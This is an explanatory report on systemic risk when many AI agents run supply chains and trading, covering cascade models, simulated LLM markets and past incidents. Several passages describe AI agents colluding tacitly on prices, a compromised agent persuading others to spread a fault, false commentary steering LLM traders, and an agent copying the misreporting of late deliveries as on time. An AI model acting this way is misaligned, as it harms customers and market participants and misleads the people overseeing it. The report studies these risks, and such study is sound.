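In their worked example, M is 1, p is 3%, m is 0.15 and w is 5%. In a hundred typical years, the shared fault occurs in three, when each agent loses 1.15 on average. In the other 97, each loses 0.15 on average. The worst five years therefore average 0.75 (three at 1.15 and two at 0.15), compared with 0.18 over all hundred years. Adding more agents would smooth out their separate mistakes but would not reduce the shared loss in the three bad years. The researchers' simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752 for the worst five percent of years.

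The same calculation works for the refrigerated shops. In the worst 5% of years, a chain of 100 shops loses on average about 3.4% of them if their controllers are independent and 20% if they share the fault. With 10,000 shops, the average loss falls to about 1.2% with independent controllers but is still 20% with the shared fault.

The theorem is sound, but its result depends on the size and likelihood of the shared fault, which nobody has measured for AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and describe calibration as the central open problem. They also argue that when harm is irreversible, monitoring cannot lower the floor, and that the remedy is to expose fewer agents to the fault or remove the agents' ability to do the damage. This follows largely from their assumption that detection comes after the harmful act. The assumption fits an irreversible payment but not a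 warming refrigerator, whose alarm may sound hours before the food spoils.

The same study also considers agents that share no model but copy part of what their peers do, and copy more in a crisis. If the copied share rises from 10% in normal times to 60% in the 3% of periods that are stressful, the expected loss is 0.17, but the worst 5% of losses average 0.29. Buying from different suppliers would not remove that gap. Nagaraj and Lee describe the rise in copying under stress as an untested conjecture.

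### Cascades between two networks

One firm's failure can also cause others to fail in sequence. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each network consists of points, or nodes, joined by random links. Every power station depends on one computer, which in turn depends on that station. A node works only while it belongs to the core, the largest connected cluster in its own network.

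The cascade begins when some power stations fail, and the computers they power fail too. These failures cut other stations off from the core of the grid, so those stations and their computers also stop. Because the two networks have different links, the losses then cut off a different set of computers, and the power stations that depend on them fail. This repeats until both cores are stable or nothing is left.

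The formula for the outcome is short when the networks are large and each node has a links on average. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and P the share that still work at the end. Then

- for one network alone, P = p × (1 − e^(−aP));
- for two coupled networks, P = p × (1 − e^(−aP))².

The term in brackets is the chance that a node is linked to the core. It is squared because a node in the coupled system has to be linked to the core in both networks. A single network collapses when p drops to 1/a, while two coupled networks collapse when p drops to 2.4554/a. (The abstract gives the constant as 2.445, but the equations give 2.4554.) With four links per node, a single network collapses after losing 75% of its nodes, and two coupled networks collapse after losing about 39%.

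Solving the formulas for four links per node shows how sudden the collapse is:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

One more percentage point of damage cuts the share of working nodes in the coupled system from 37% to zero, so an engineer who monitored only that share might see little warning. Highly connected hubs make a single network more resistant to random failures, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make coupled networks more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

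Food and finance do not fit this picture well, because food depends on finance more than finance depends on food. A shop needs the card network to sell bread, but the card network keeps running when a shop closes. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models two networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. If every node in the second network depends on the first, but fewer than about 21% of the first network's nodes depend on the second, the second declines gradually to zero as the first loses nodes. At that boundary, with four links per node, the second network reaches zero only after the first has lost 54% of its nodes, when about a fifth of the first network is still working. If the first network is the payment system and the second is the shops, the payment system's dependence on the shops is probably below the boundary, where the decline is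 gradual.

This is less reassuring once geography is considered, because food travels between neighbouring places more than between random ones. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) modelled two grids in which each node links only to its neighbours within its own grid, but may depend on a partner anywhere in the other. It found that such grids collapse abruptly at any level of dependence on each other. A single grid fails after losing about 41% of its nodes, and two fully coupled grids fail after losing about 17%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review by Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, reports that the decline is gradual again when all the partners are close by.

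The rule that a node fails when it leaves the core is also too strict for many real systems. People in a valley with its own mill, bakery and cash could still buy bread for some time after losing contact with the rest of the country. Valdez and colleagues note that engineers may deliberately split a power grid into islands to stop a cascade. They also stress that such models show possible mechanisms and do not predict what a particular system will do.

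Coupling can even make a system safer. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) simulated Poland's 2,383-node power grid alongside a communication network. When they included the flow of electricity and the operators' ability to respond, more coupling reduced the damage, because the communication network helped operators relieve overloaded lines. Coupling did harm only in an extreme version in which each communication failure immediately stopped the power at the same place. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) likewise found that the benefits of interdependence can balance its drawbacks. Similarly, cutting a miller's ties to his bank would protect him from the bank's troubles, but he could no longer borrow from it to buy grain elsewhere if his supplier failed.

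AI agents can also spread failures through the messages they send one another. Nagaraj and Lee model a compromised agent that spreads a fault both by technical means and by persuading other agents to act. If each compromised agent passes the fault to fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. A fleet with an average of 0.8 by technical means therefore looks safe, but persuasion can add another 0.4. This brings the total to 1.2, and an outbreak can then reach 31% of the agents. Adding the two averages is valid only if a persuaded agent can then spread the fault by both routes, which may be too pessimistic.

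### Buffers and speed

The cascade models count rounds of failure, not minutes, but time often decides whether people go without. A shortage begins when

repair time > stock ÷ rate of use

A supermarket that has 1,000 litres of milk and sells 500 litres a day can last two days without a delivery. If its ordering system is down for three days, it has no milk on the third. Emergency deliveries of 250 litres a day would stretch the stock to four days and prevent the shortage. Without these deliveries, the stock would last only one day if worried customers bought twice as much as usual.

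The same comparison applies to payments and trading, but on very different timescales:

| | Buffer | How long it lasts | Time to repair or stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh milk | Two days' stock | 48 hours | 24 hours | No shortage |
| Card payments | Customers' cash | 4 hours | 6 hours | Two hours of lost sales |
| Automated trading | £10 million of capital, with losses of £1 million a second | 10 seconds | 2 minutes for a person | The firm is ruined before anyone acts |

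Repair times vary, so a stock that outlasts the average repair can still run out. A common simple model assumes that an unfinished repair always has the same chance of being finished in the next hour, however long it has already taken. The chance that a repair outlasts the stock is then e^(−stock time/average repair time). If repairs take 12 hours on average, a shop with a 48-hour stock runs out in about 2% of failures. If the shop halves its stock to save money, it runs out in about 14%.

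*Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous technologies, gives the classic account of why speed is dangerous. Perrow argued that in a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order and there is little slack, so designers must build in buffers beforehand. On a trading floor, for example, nobody can improvise a response in ten seconds. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise after something goes wrong, as when a grocer with a broken ordering system telephones a dairy.

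Perrow worried most about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, in which small faults combine in ways that operators did not foresee. He argued that complexity requires people on the spot who can investigate and use their judgement, while tight coupling requires immediate responses fixed in advance, and that organisations struggle to provide both. AI agents could make this conflict worse, because they are harder to predict than rule-based controllers and can act faster than a supervisor can follow.

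Nagaraj and Lee apply the same idea by counting only safeguards that can act before the harm is done. They also account for the possibility that safeguards weaken just as the danger grows. In one example, an agent can do 0.3 units of harm in calm conditions, and its controls can contain 1.5. Under stress, the possible harm rises to 2.2 and the controls can contain only 0.6, although nobody has changed the system.

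Speed can also help contain failures. An automatic limit can stop a trading program within milliseconds, and a sensor can alert an engineer before a shop's staff notice that the milk is warm. The coupled networks described above also offer a chance to intervene. With four links per node and 40% of nodes removed, the share in the working core falls to 53%, then 43%, 39% and 36% in successive rounds. The decline slows to about 1.5 points a round near 30%, then speeds up again until the share reaches zero. Valdez and colleagues suggest that a small effort during the slow phase could stop the collapse. If each round takes a day, as it might among grain merchants waiting for payment, there is time to arrange emergency credit, but if each takes a millisecond, only measures already in place can help.

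Repair time also depends on how many firms fail at once. If a chain has five refrigeration engineers and each visit takes four hours, a single broken shop is working again in four hours. If all 100 shops fail together, the last one waits 80 hours, even with the engineers working around the clock, and chilled food would spoil long before that. But if the supplier can correct a software fault remotely, one update might restore every shop within the hour, provided the shops' controllers can still receive it.

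## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets and supply chains

The mathematical models depend on quantities such as how closely agents' errors match and how much agents copy one another. Researchers have begun to measure these by putting language models into small artificial markets and supply chains, where they can hold everything else fixed and rerun the same simulated day. The agents in these tests usually do less than a firm's agents might. In most tests, a program describes the situation to a language model, prompts it for one order or trade, and carries it out, and the model can't look anything up or call a supplier.

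### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Herding means ignoring one's own information and doing what others do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, looked for it by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, in which the traders were 32 finance professionals in London.

The traders deal in one asset, which is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the price starts at 50. Each trader has a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. She also sees the price and the earlier trades, and states whether she would buy, sell or stay out for each colour. A computer picks one trader to act, and a dealer called the market maker adjusts the price. Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

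The experiment has two main versions. In the first, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so a trader's best strategy is always to follow her own signal. In the second, the market maker puts the chance that a trade comes from an informed trader at 14%, while informed traders know that it is 95%. The price therefore moves too little, and a trader can profit from the information in earlier trades. For example, after four purchases, one sale and one abstention, the price is only 62. A trader who combines those trades with her own signal should value the asset at 96 after a white signal and 83 after a blue one, so she should buy either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal, valued the asset at 70 and 30, and would have sold after a blue signal.

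The models followed their signals in 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. In the first version, the models made the same trade regardless of the signal in 9% of decisions, and those trades went against the crowd. The figure for the professionals was 19%. In the second version, the figures were 0% for the models and 12% for the professionals.

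The averages combine models that behaved very differently. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only 37% of the time and Nova Pro 38%, both below the professionals. Those two models often traded on one colour and stayed out on the other, which is cautious but isn't herding.

The models never followed the crowd in the second version, even though doing so would have paid in 37% of their decisions, so their independence was not a sign of skill. In a further test, described in an updated version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) told the models whenever theory favoured following the crowd. The models then made the same trade regardless of the signal in 59% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's money.

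The paper's abstract describes this as guiding the models to maximise profit, but a general instruction to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits did not make them herd. A bank might therefore see little herding if it only tells its agent to make money, but more if it trains the agent on trading profits, because the agent could learn for itself that following other traders is sometimes profitable.

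Hansen and Lee also used the observed behaviour to simulate markets lasting 100 periods. With the specially instructed models, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of the markets. In the worst market, it was wrong by 99.99 out of a possible 100 because traders had herded on a false signal. A regulator who looked only at typical markets would miss the risk of such large errors.

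Changing the colours exposed another weakness. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models did as well as before. When the researchers swapped the two, only 51% of decisions followed the signal and a quarter went directly against it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all of those reversed decisions, getting every one of its choices wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If many firms had used the older model, a familiar signal with an unfamiliar meaning could have led them all to make the same mistake at once without copying one another.

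Liu, in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, accepts that the models herded less than people did but doubts how much this says about financial stability. The human results date from before 2009, and traders may have changed since. The models may also have learned not to herd from the professionals whom AI companies hire to help train them. Liu's most damaging objection is that almost all the information available to an AI trader is public. The experiment gives each trader an independent private signal, which leaves out much of the problem.

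### Whether capable models make the same errors

To study what happens when the information is shared, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. For each model, they then fitted a line relating its trades to the price gap and kept the residuals, the differences between the model's trades and the line's predictions. If two models both bought more than their lines predicted in the same scenarios, their residuals were correlated.

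Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, residuals matched more closely when the two models were more capable on general tests. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference. The residuals of two strong models from rival companies were more alike than those of two weak models from one company. Because the floor described in the previous section is about half of a single model's variance, even a very large group of these models would average out errors only about as well as two independent traders.

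The 21 pairs provide less evidence for that result than 21 separate observations would, because each model appears in six pairs. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so only three or four pairs come from the same company, too few to rule out a company effect. A leftover is not necessarily an error, because two good models might both respond sensibly to high volatility. Weak models may look independent partly because they answer erratically, although averaging five answers reduces this problem.

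Ross and colleagues then built a market with a single asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed one language model at a time with traders who placed random orders. As the model's share of traders rose, the price stayed closer to the true value. All three models tested had this effect. It was strongest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively when the price differed from the true value.

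The benefit disappeared when every agent read the same false commentary. In each round, eight items all claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. If an agent believes the commentary, it estimates the value at about 92 to 96, so it sells when it should buy. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times that in markets with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, whereas all three models had done so every time when the commentary was harmless.

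The researchers deliberately gave every agent the same false information, so the experiment measures vulnerability, not how often such a falsehood would take hold. All the agents in each market also ran on the same language model, so the finding that rival companies' models resemble one another comes from the questionnaire-like test. No one has shown that a mix of models would fail as badly in this market.

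The two studies conflict much less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Hansen and Lee measured whether models abandon their own information, while Ross and colleagues measured whether models react alike to common information. A model can rarely do the first and still often do the second. For example, 100 traders might always follow their signals, each of which is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, most of the traders will be wrong at once in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. If all 100 read one shared signal, they will all be wrong in 30% of cases. No trader herds in either situation. Hansen and Lee note that traders' signals may become more alike if AI also interprets the news for them.

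Disagreement remains over how much private information AI traders will have. A grain merchant's agent might know which local silos are full, while an investment fund's agent may know only what every other fund can read. The reassuring result applies better to the merchant's agent than to the fund's.

Using many different models would not necessarily stabilize a market. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated asset markets and found that mixtures of them could produce highly variable prices without any outside shock. Some agents that raised their own profits also made prices more volatile.

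### How trading programs learn to hold back

Traders can also distort prices by competing too little. Suppose two trading programs both have information showing that a wheat contract is worth more than its price. If both buy modestly, each makes £10 a round. If one buys heavily and the other modestly, the heavy buyer makes £14 and the other £4. If both buy heavily, the price rises quickly and each makes only £6. In a single round, each program makes more by buying heavily whatever the other does, so both buy heavily and the price soon reaches the true value.

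Neither program starts with this information. Each learns by reinforcement: it tries modest and heavy orders, and scores each one, for each pattern of recent prices, by the profit in that round and later ones. One program soon learns that after a sudden price jump, which means its rival has bought heavily, it earns £6 by buying heavily too and only £4 by holding back. Each heavy purchase by the rival is now followed by several poor rounds. If there are three, a heavy purchase earns the rival 14 + 6 + 6 + 6 = £32 over four rounds, while restraint earns £40. The rival's score for heavy buying drops, so it learns to hold back, and the first program learns to do so in the same way. The programs do this without exchanging messages, because the price reveals enough about what each has done.

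Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found in simulations that AI trading programs came to earn more than competition would allow. They also identified a second route to these profits that doesn't depend on retaliation. In a noisy market, a program may place a large order, lose money through bad luck and give such orders such a low score that it rarely tries them again. The score then stays too low, even though large orders are profitable on average. If every program learns this way, they all trade too cautiously.

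Hansen and Lee distinguish this from herding, in which traders imitate others without coordinating. The harm also differs, because programs that hold back can leave prices steady but wrong. A farmer who sells wheat futures may then lock in too low a price without seeing anything unusual in the market.

Language models can reach similar results with far less trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked language models to set prices for competing sellers and found that the prices settled above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the models' instructions affected how far above that level prices rose.

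Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, found no collusion in a simulated supply chain. Four agents each ran one company and could post messages to one another, but the rules forbade side payments and deals that would hurt customers. No message proposed a payment, and most shared stock levels, orders and forecasts. This is weak evidence against collusion because the agents knew that the organiser recorded violations and they had no way to transfer money, and because a keyword search of their messages could not detect the silent restraint that Dou and colleagues describe.

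### Small changes in demand and large swings in orders

Supply chains can be unstable even without rivalry, and business schools have taught this with the beer distribution game since the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide only how much to order from the next company up the chain. Goods take weeks to arrive, holding stock costs money, and running out costs more. Only the retailer sees what customers buy.

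Suppose customers buy 100 bags of flour a week, and each company wants two weeks' supply in stock or on order. Each also assumes that this week's orders will continue. If customers buy 110 bags, the retailer orders 130, which replaces the 110 sold and adds 20 to raise its two weeks' supply from 200 to 220. The wholesaler's orders have risen by 30, so it orders 130 plus another 60, or 190. The distributor orders 370 by the same rule. After a 10% rise in sales, the factory plans to make 910 bags, about nine times its usual output.

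The following week, customers buy 110 bags again. The retailer now has enough stock, so it orders only 110. The wholesaler takes this as a fall in demand and cuts its order to 70. The distributor, which has far more on the way than it wants, orders nothing. Economists call this growth in swings up the supply chain the bullwhip effect. People make it worse when they forget goods they have ordered but not yet received, and order them again.

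In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play a supply chain game and compared their results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. The older models' costs were roughly double the students'. Among newer models, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% and Qwen-3 4B, a small model, by 77%. With a spending cap and better information, the best set-up cut costs by up to 80%.

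But the same model could do well in one game and badly in the next, even though customers behaved identically. These are the costs over 30 repeats of a 25-week game:

| | Average cost | Worst game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 |

Based on the reported savings, an average student team's costs were roughly 5,900 to 6,900. GPT-5 mini's costs were therefore lower than the students' on average but considerably higher in its worst game.

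Long and colleagues call the underlying instability "agent bullwhip". A slightly different order by the retailer's agent changes what the wholesaler's agent sees, and the difference grows up the chain and over time. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week. The researchers tried taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers for each order, but the instability persisted. A majority vote removes random errors but not those that most of the answers share, such as overreacting to a backlog.

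Other remedies worked better. A cap on each agent's spending reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, mainly by preventing panic orders. A bank's credit limit might have the same effect on a real food company, in which case dependence on finance would make the supply chain steadier. Extra training on simulated games, taking into account costs at all four companies, produced the improvement in the last row of the table. When the researchers trained each company's model separately on its own costs, orders became only slightly steadier. Training on every company's costs would be difficult in a real supply chain, because a mill and a supermarket rarely show each other their accounts.

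Amar's experiment used a different supply chain and a tougher comparison, a textbook rule that tops up stock to a target. Three small language models played for 12 periods, with customers buying about 12 units in each. Amar divided the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand. For the retailer, this ratio was about 6 to 7 under the textbook rule and 7 to 25 with the models. For the supplier at the far end of the chain, it ranged from 13 to 179 with the models, sometimes below the ratio under the textbook rule and often above it.

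The models caused many of these swings by ordering in batches, although batching saved them nothing. One retailer's agent, for example, ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Customers still received at least 94% of what they wanted in every game, including those in which a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. Stocks along the chain absorbed the swings, so the instability cost the companies money but caused only small shortages for customers.

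Results varied widely between reruns of this experiment, so all such numbers call for caution. With the same model, fire and customer demand, the supplier's ratio was 8 in one run and 134 in the next. Technical faults also distorted the first round of results. When a request to a model failed, the program treated the missing answer as an order of zero, so 22 of one model's 288 decisions were actually failed requests. A real bakery whose ordering system made that mistake would run out of flour even if its agent had made no bad decisions.

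In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) found that good information can also make things worse. They added an import port to the supply chain and warned every company of a 50% chance that a typhoon would close it for three days. The importer would lose 12 units of supply if the port closed, so a reasonable precaution is to order 0.5 × 12 = 6 extra units. Chains run by language models ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain that followed this rule. In most chains, even the retailer and wholesaler stocked up, although neither received goods directly through the port.

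On average, the warning raised costs for all four models tested, significantly for two, while it lowered costs under the best fixed rule. Even when the port did close, the warning did not measurably reduce the AI chains' costs. The test shows how one accurate public forecast could set off excessive orders at every stage of a food supply chain. However, it covered only ten patterns of customer demand, and no people played the same game, so it does not show that human buyers would have reacted less strongly.

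Whether AI agents damp or worsen the swings depends largely on what they replace. Newer models can beat students, who are notoriously poor at the beer game, but they often do worse than a simple formula. A supermarket that already uses such a formula could therefore get worse results by switching to an AI agent. For now, the formula looks like the safer choice for routine orders.

### What the simulations leave out

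No real company loses money in these experiments. Hansen and Lee varied the traders' promised pay, and the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions when promised nothing and 95% when promised £1 million per unit of game money. Large stakes do not seem to make a model more careful, but they do affect the firm that owns it. Managers may switch off an agent after a bad week, which would make a real market safer than the simulated one. Lenders may also demand cash after a loss and force the firm to sell, which would push prices down further and make the real market more dangerous.

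The experiments also leave out people who could intervene. A wholesaler who receives an order for no flour, then one for 900 bags, would normally ring the customer before hiring a lorry. The agents in the beer game could not do this, and the typhoon experiment had no port manager who could give priority to food. Human intervention should therefore reduce many of the swings in orders, which develop over days, but it would help much less in a market where the damage takes seconds.

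The simulated markets also have few of the rules and participants that restrain real ones. In the market built by Ross and colleagues, the dealer kept offering to trade at a fixed margin however wrong the price became, and no exchange paused trading. A real dealer might widen the margin or withdraw, leaving a miller unable to hedge. But a trader who did not believe the false commentary would have had good reason to buy, and the market with only AI traders had no such trader. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) states that its simulations are not forecasts of real crises, and the same is true of the other market experiments.

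The traders in Hansen and Lee's experiment could copy only one another's trades, so the experiment does not show whether agents would also copy misconduct. For example, if one delivery agent were rewarded for marking late lorries as on time, others that saw this might do the same.

None of the experiments connects a food supply chain to a working financial system. Amar's companies could not borrow, and the traders' assets were not tied to any harvest. Testing how the two sectors affect each other would require at least a miller whose agent borrows from a bank to buy grain, and a bank whose agent monitors the price of wheat.

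Firms, attackers and models also change. After an episode of panic ordering, a supermarket would probably cap its agent's spending, while an attacker who profited from a false report would look for a more convincing one. Some faults may disappear in newer models, as the one with swapped colours did in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut supply-chain costs by 70% in Long and colleagues' tests. Most of the models in the trading experiments are now well behind the best available, so their error rates are poor estimates for today's agents. Ross and colleagues' results suggest that better models may make fewer errors but that those errors may be more alike across models. Repeated tests on current models are needed to show which effect is larger.

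## Incidents in automated finance

In real finance, unlike in the simulations, firms run out of capital and frightened customers leave. Detailed trading records exist for the Flash Crash of 2010 and the ruin of Knight Capital in 2012, both of which involved simple trading programs. At Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, people decided to withdraw their money and did so through fast payments. Evidence on the outages of November 2026 is much thinner and comes mostly from statements by the organisations affected. No AI agent is known to have caused any of these events.

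### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when an investment fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it already owned, much as a farmer sells wheat futures in case the price of wheat falls before she sells her crop.

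The official account is a joint study by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. It dates from 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The main events, in New York time, appear in a long quotation from the study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*:

- **2.32 p.m.** The company's selling program started.
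- **2.32 to 2.45 p.m.** The program sold about 35,000 contracts. Fast trading firms bought many of them at first. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
- **2.45 and 28 seconds.** Buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level early that day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
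- **2.45 and 33 seconds.** Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then rose.
- **3.08 p.m.** The E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the fall.

The selling program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. This rule is sensible when high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But on 6 May, the fast firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the official study, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the last 14 seconds before the pause but bought only about 200 more than they sold. If such trading doubled the volume to 40,000, the program would try to sell 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived.

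During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The price fell until the pause and recovered after it, so the pause probably helped, though buyers might have returned without it. The pause covered only the futures market. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2.40 level.

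Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast firms' behaviour using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides. They grouped the accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so that reactions to the crash would not affect the grouping. The fast firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. As prices fell, the market makers changed their trading pattern but the fast firms did not.

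The fast firms' trading can do damage even when its pattern has not changed. Across the three ordinary days, these firms accounted for about 34% of aggressive selling, meaning sales that accept a waiting buyer's price at once. Their share rose to 55% in the last 100 contracts before each fall in the price and dropped to 15% just after it. In *'Flash Crash'*, a summary of the research, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) describe this as selling before prices decrease. On a calm day this pattern costs slower traders a little money, but on 6 May it helped to use up the few buying orders left. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concludes that the fast firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

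This agrees with the official account but doesn't independently confirm it, because the official account of the futures market drew partly on an early version of the same research. Others have disputed the role of the big seller. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's program never placed orders for immediate execution, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its sell orders were of that kind. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was also manipulating the market that day. He later pleaded guilty to placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and American authorities said that his orders had added to the pressure on prices. The crash may therefore have resulted partly from an attack, even though the fund company's program followed its owner's instructions.

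Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators brought in temporary trading pauses for individual shares. In February 2011, an advisory committee of eight academics and former regulators made 14 recommendations, including extending those temporary measures, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm ruined itself in 45 minutes with code it had stopped using nine years earlier.

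Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

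In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The rest happened in one morning:

- **8.01 a.m.** An internal system began sending staff e-mails that contained the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened, but staff did not generally read messages of this type.
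- **9.30 a.m.** The market opened. Seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old function and sent an endless stream of small orders for each customer order it received.
- **The next 45 minutes.** Managers saw a huge position building up but couldn't tell where it came from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.
- **About 10.15 a.m.** Knight finally stopped the orders. From 212 customer orders, it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

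The fault left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of the fault. Many accounts give the loss as $440 million, which was the firm's first estimate.

The market survived for several reasons. Knight bought some shares and sold others in nearly equal amounts, so it did not push the whole market in one direction, as the seller in the Flash Crash had. The prices of 37 stocks did move by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. But much of Knight's loss was a gain for whoever traded with it, other brokers ran different software, and customers could take their orders elsewhere. Investors put $400 million into Knight within days, and it merged with a rival, GETCO, the following year. The result might have been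 very different if ten brokers had bought the same router from one supplier and received the same faulty release.

Since 2011, an SEC rule meant to prevent such accidents had required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses in others. It paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

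### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, though no trading program caused the collapse. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March, it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. Investors in technology start-ups told the companies they had funded to move their money, and the alarm spread through private messages and social media.

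Customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on Thursday, roughly a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday, but California's regulator closed it that morning. Thursday's withdrawals were about 25 times the daily average at Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, which lost about $17 billion over ten days in 2008.

At that speed, Silicon Valley Bank could not use its buffers. It owned bonds that it could have pledged to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in return for cash. But the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that the bank had not tested this arrangement in 2022 and was not ready to use it. A day's delay in arranging a loan was enough to make the bank fail. At Washington Mutual, the same delay would have meant about $1.7 billion in withdrawals, which a large bank can usually cover.

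It is hard to say how much of the speed came from technology. More than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 that the government insures, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money. Many were also start-ups with the same investors and the same advice. Large depositors could move money electronically long before smartphones, and Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, lost about 30% of its deposits in ten days in 1984. Online banking probably sped up smaller business customers the most, because their finance managers could act within minutes of reading a message. The case is good evidence that people can behave as alike as copies of one program when they share information and a motive, but it is weaker evidence of how AI agents would behave if they managed companies' cash.

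The run on other banks slowed after the weekend. On Sunday evening, the government promised that the bank's depositors would get all their money, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against the face value of their bonds. Signature Bank in New York had failed by then, and First Republic failed in May.

### The outages of November 2026

Over one week in November 2026, technical failures hit several organisations that millions of people depend on. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones. Microsoft's e-mail and office services failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded US flights for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase's systems failed on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages on 17 November.

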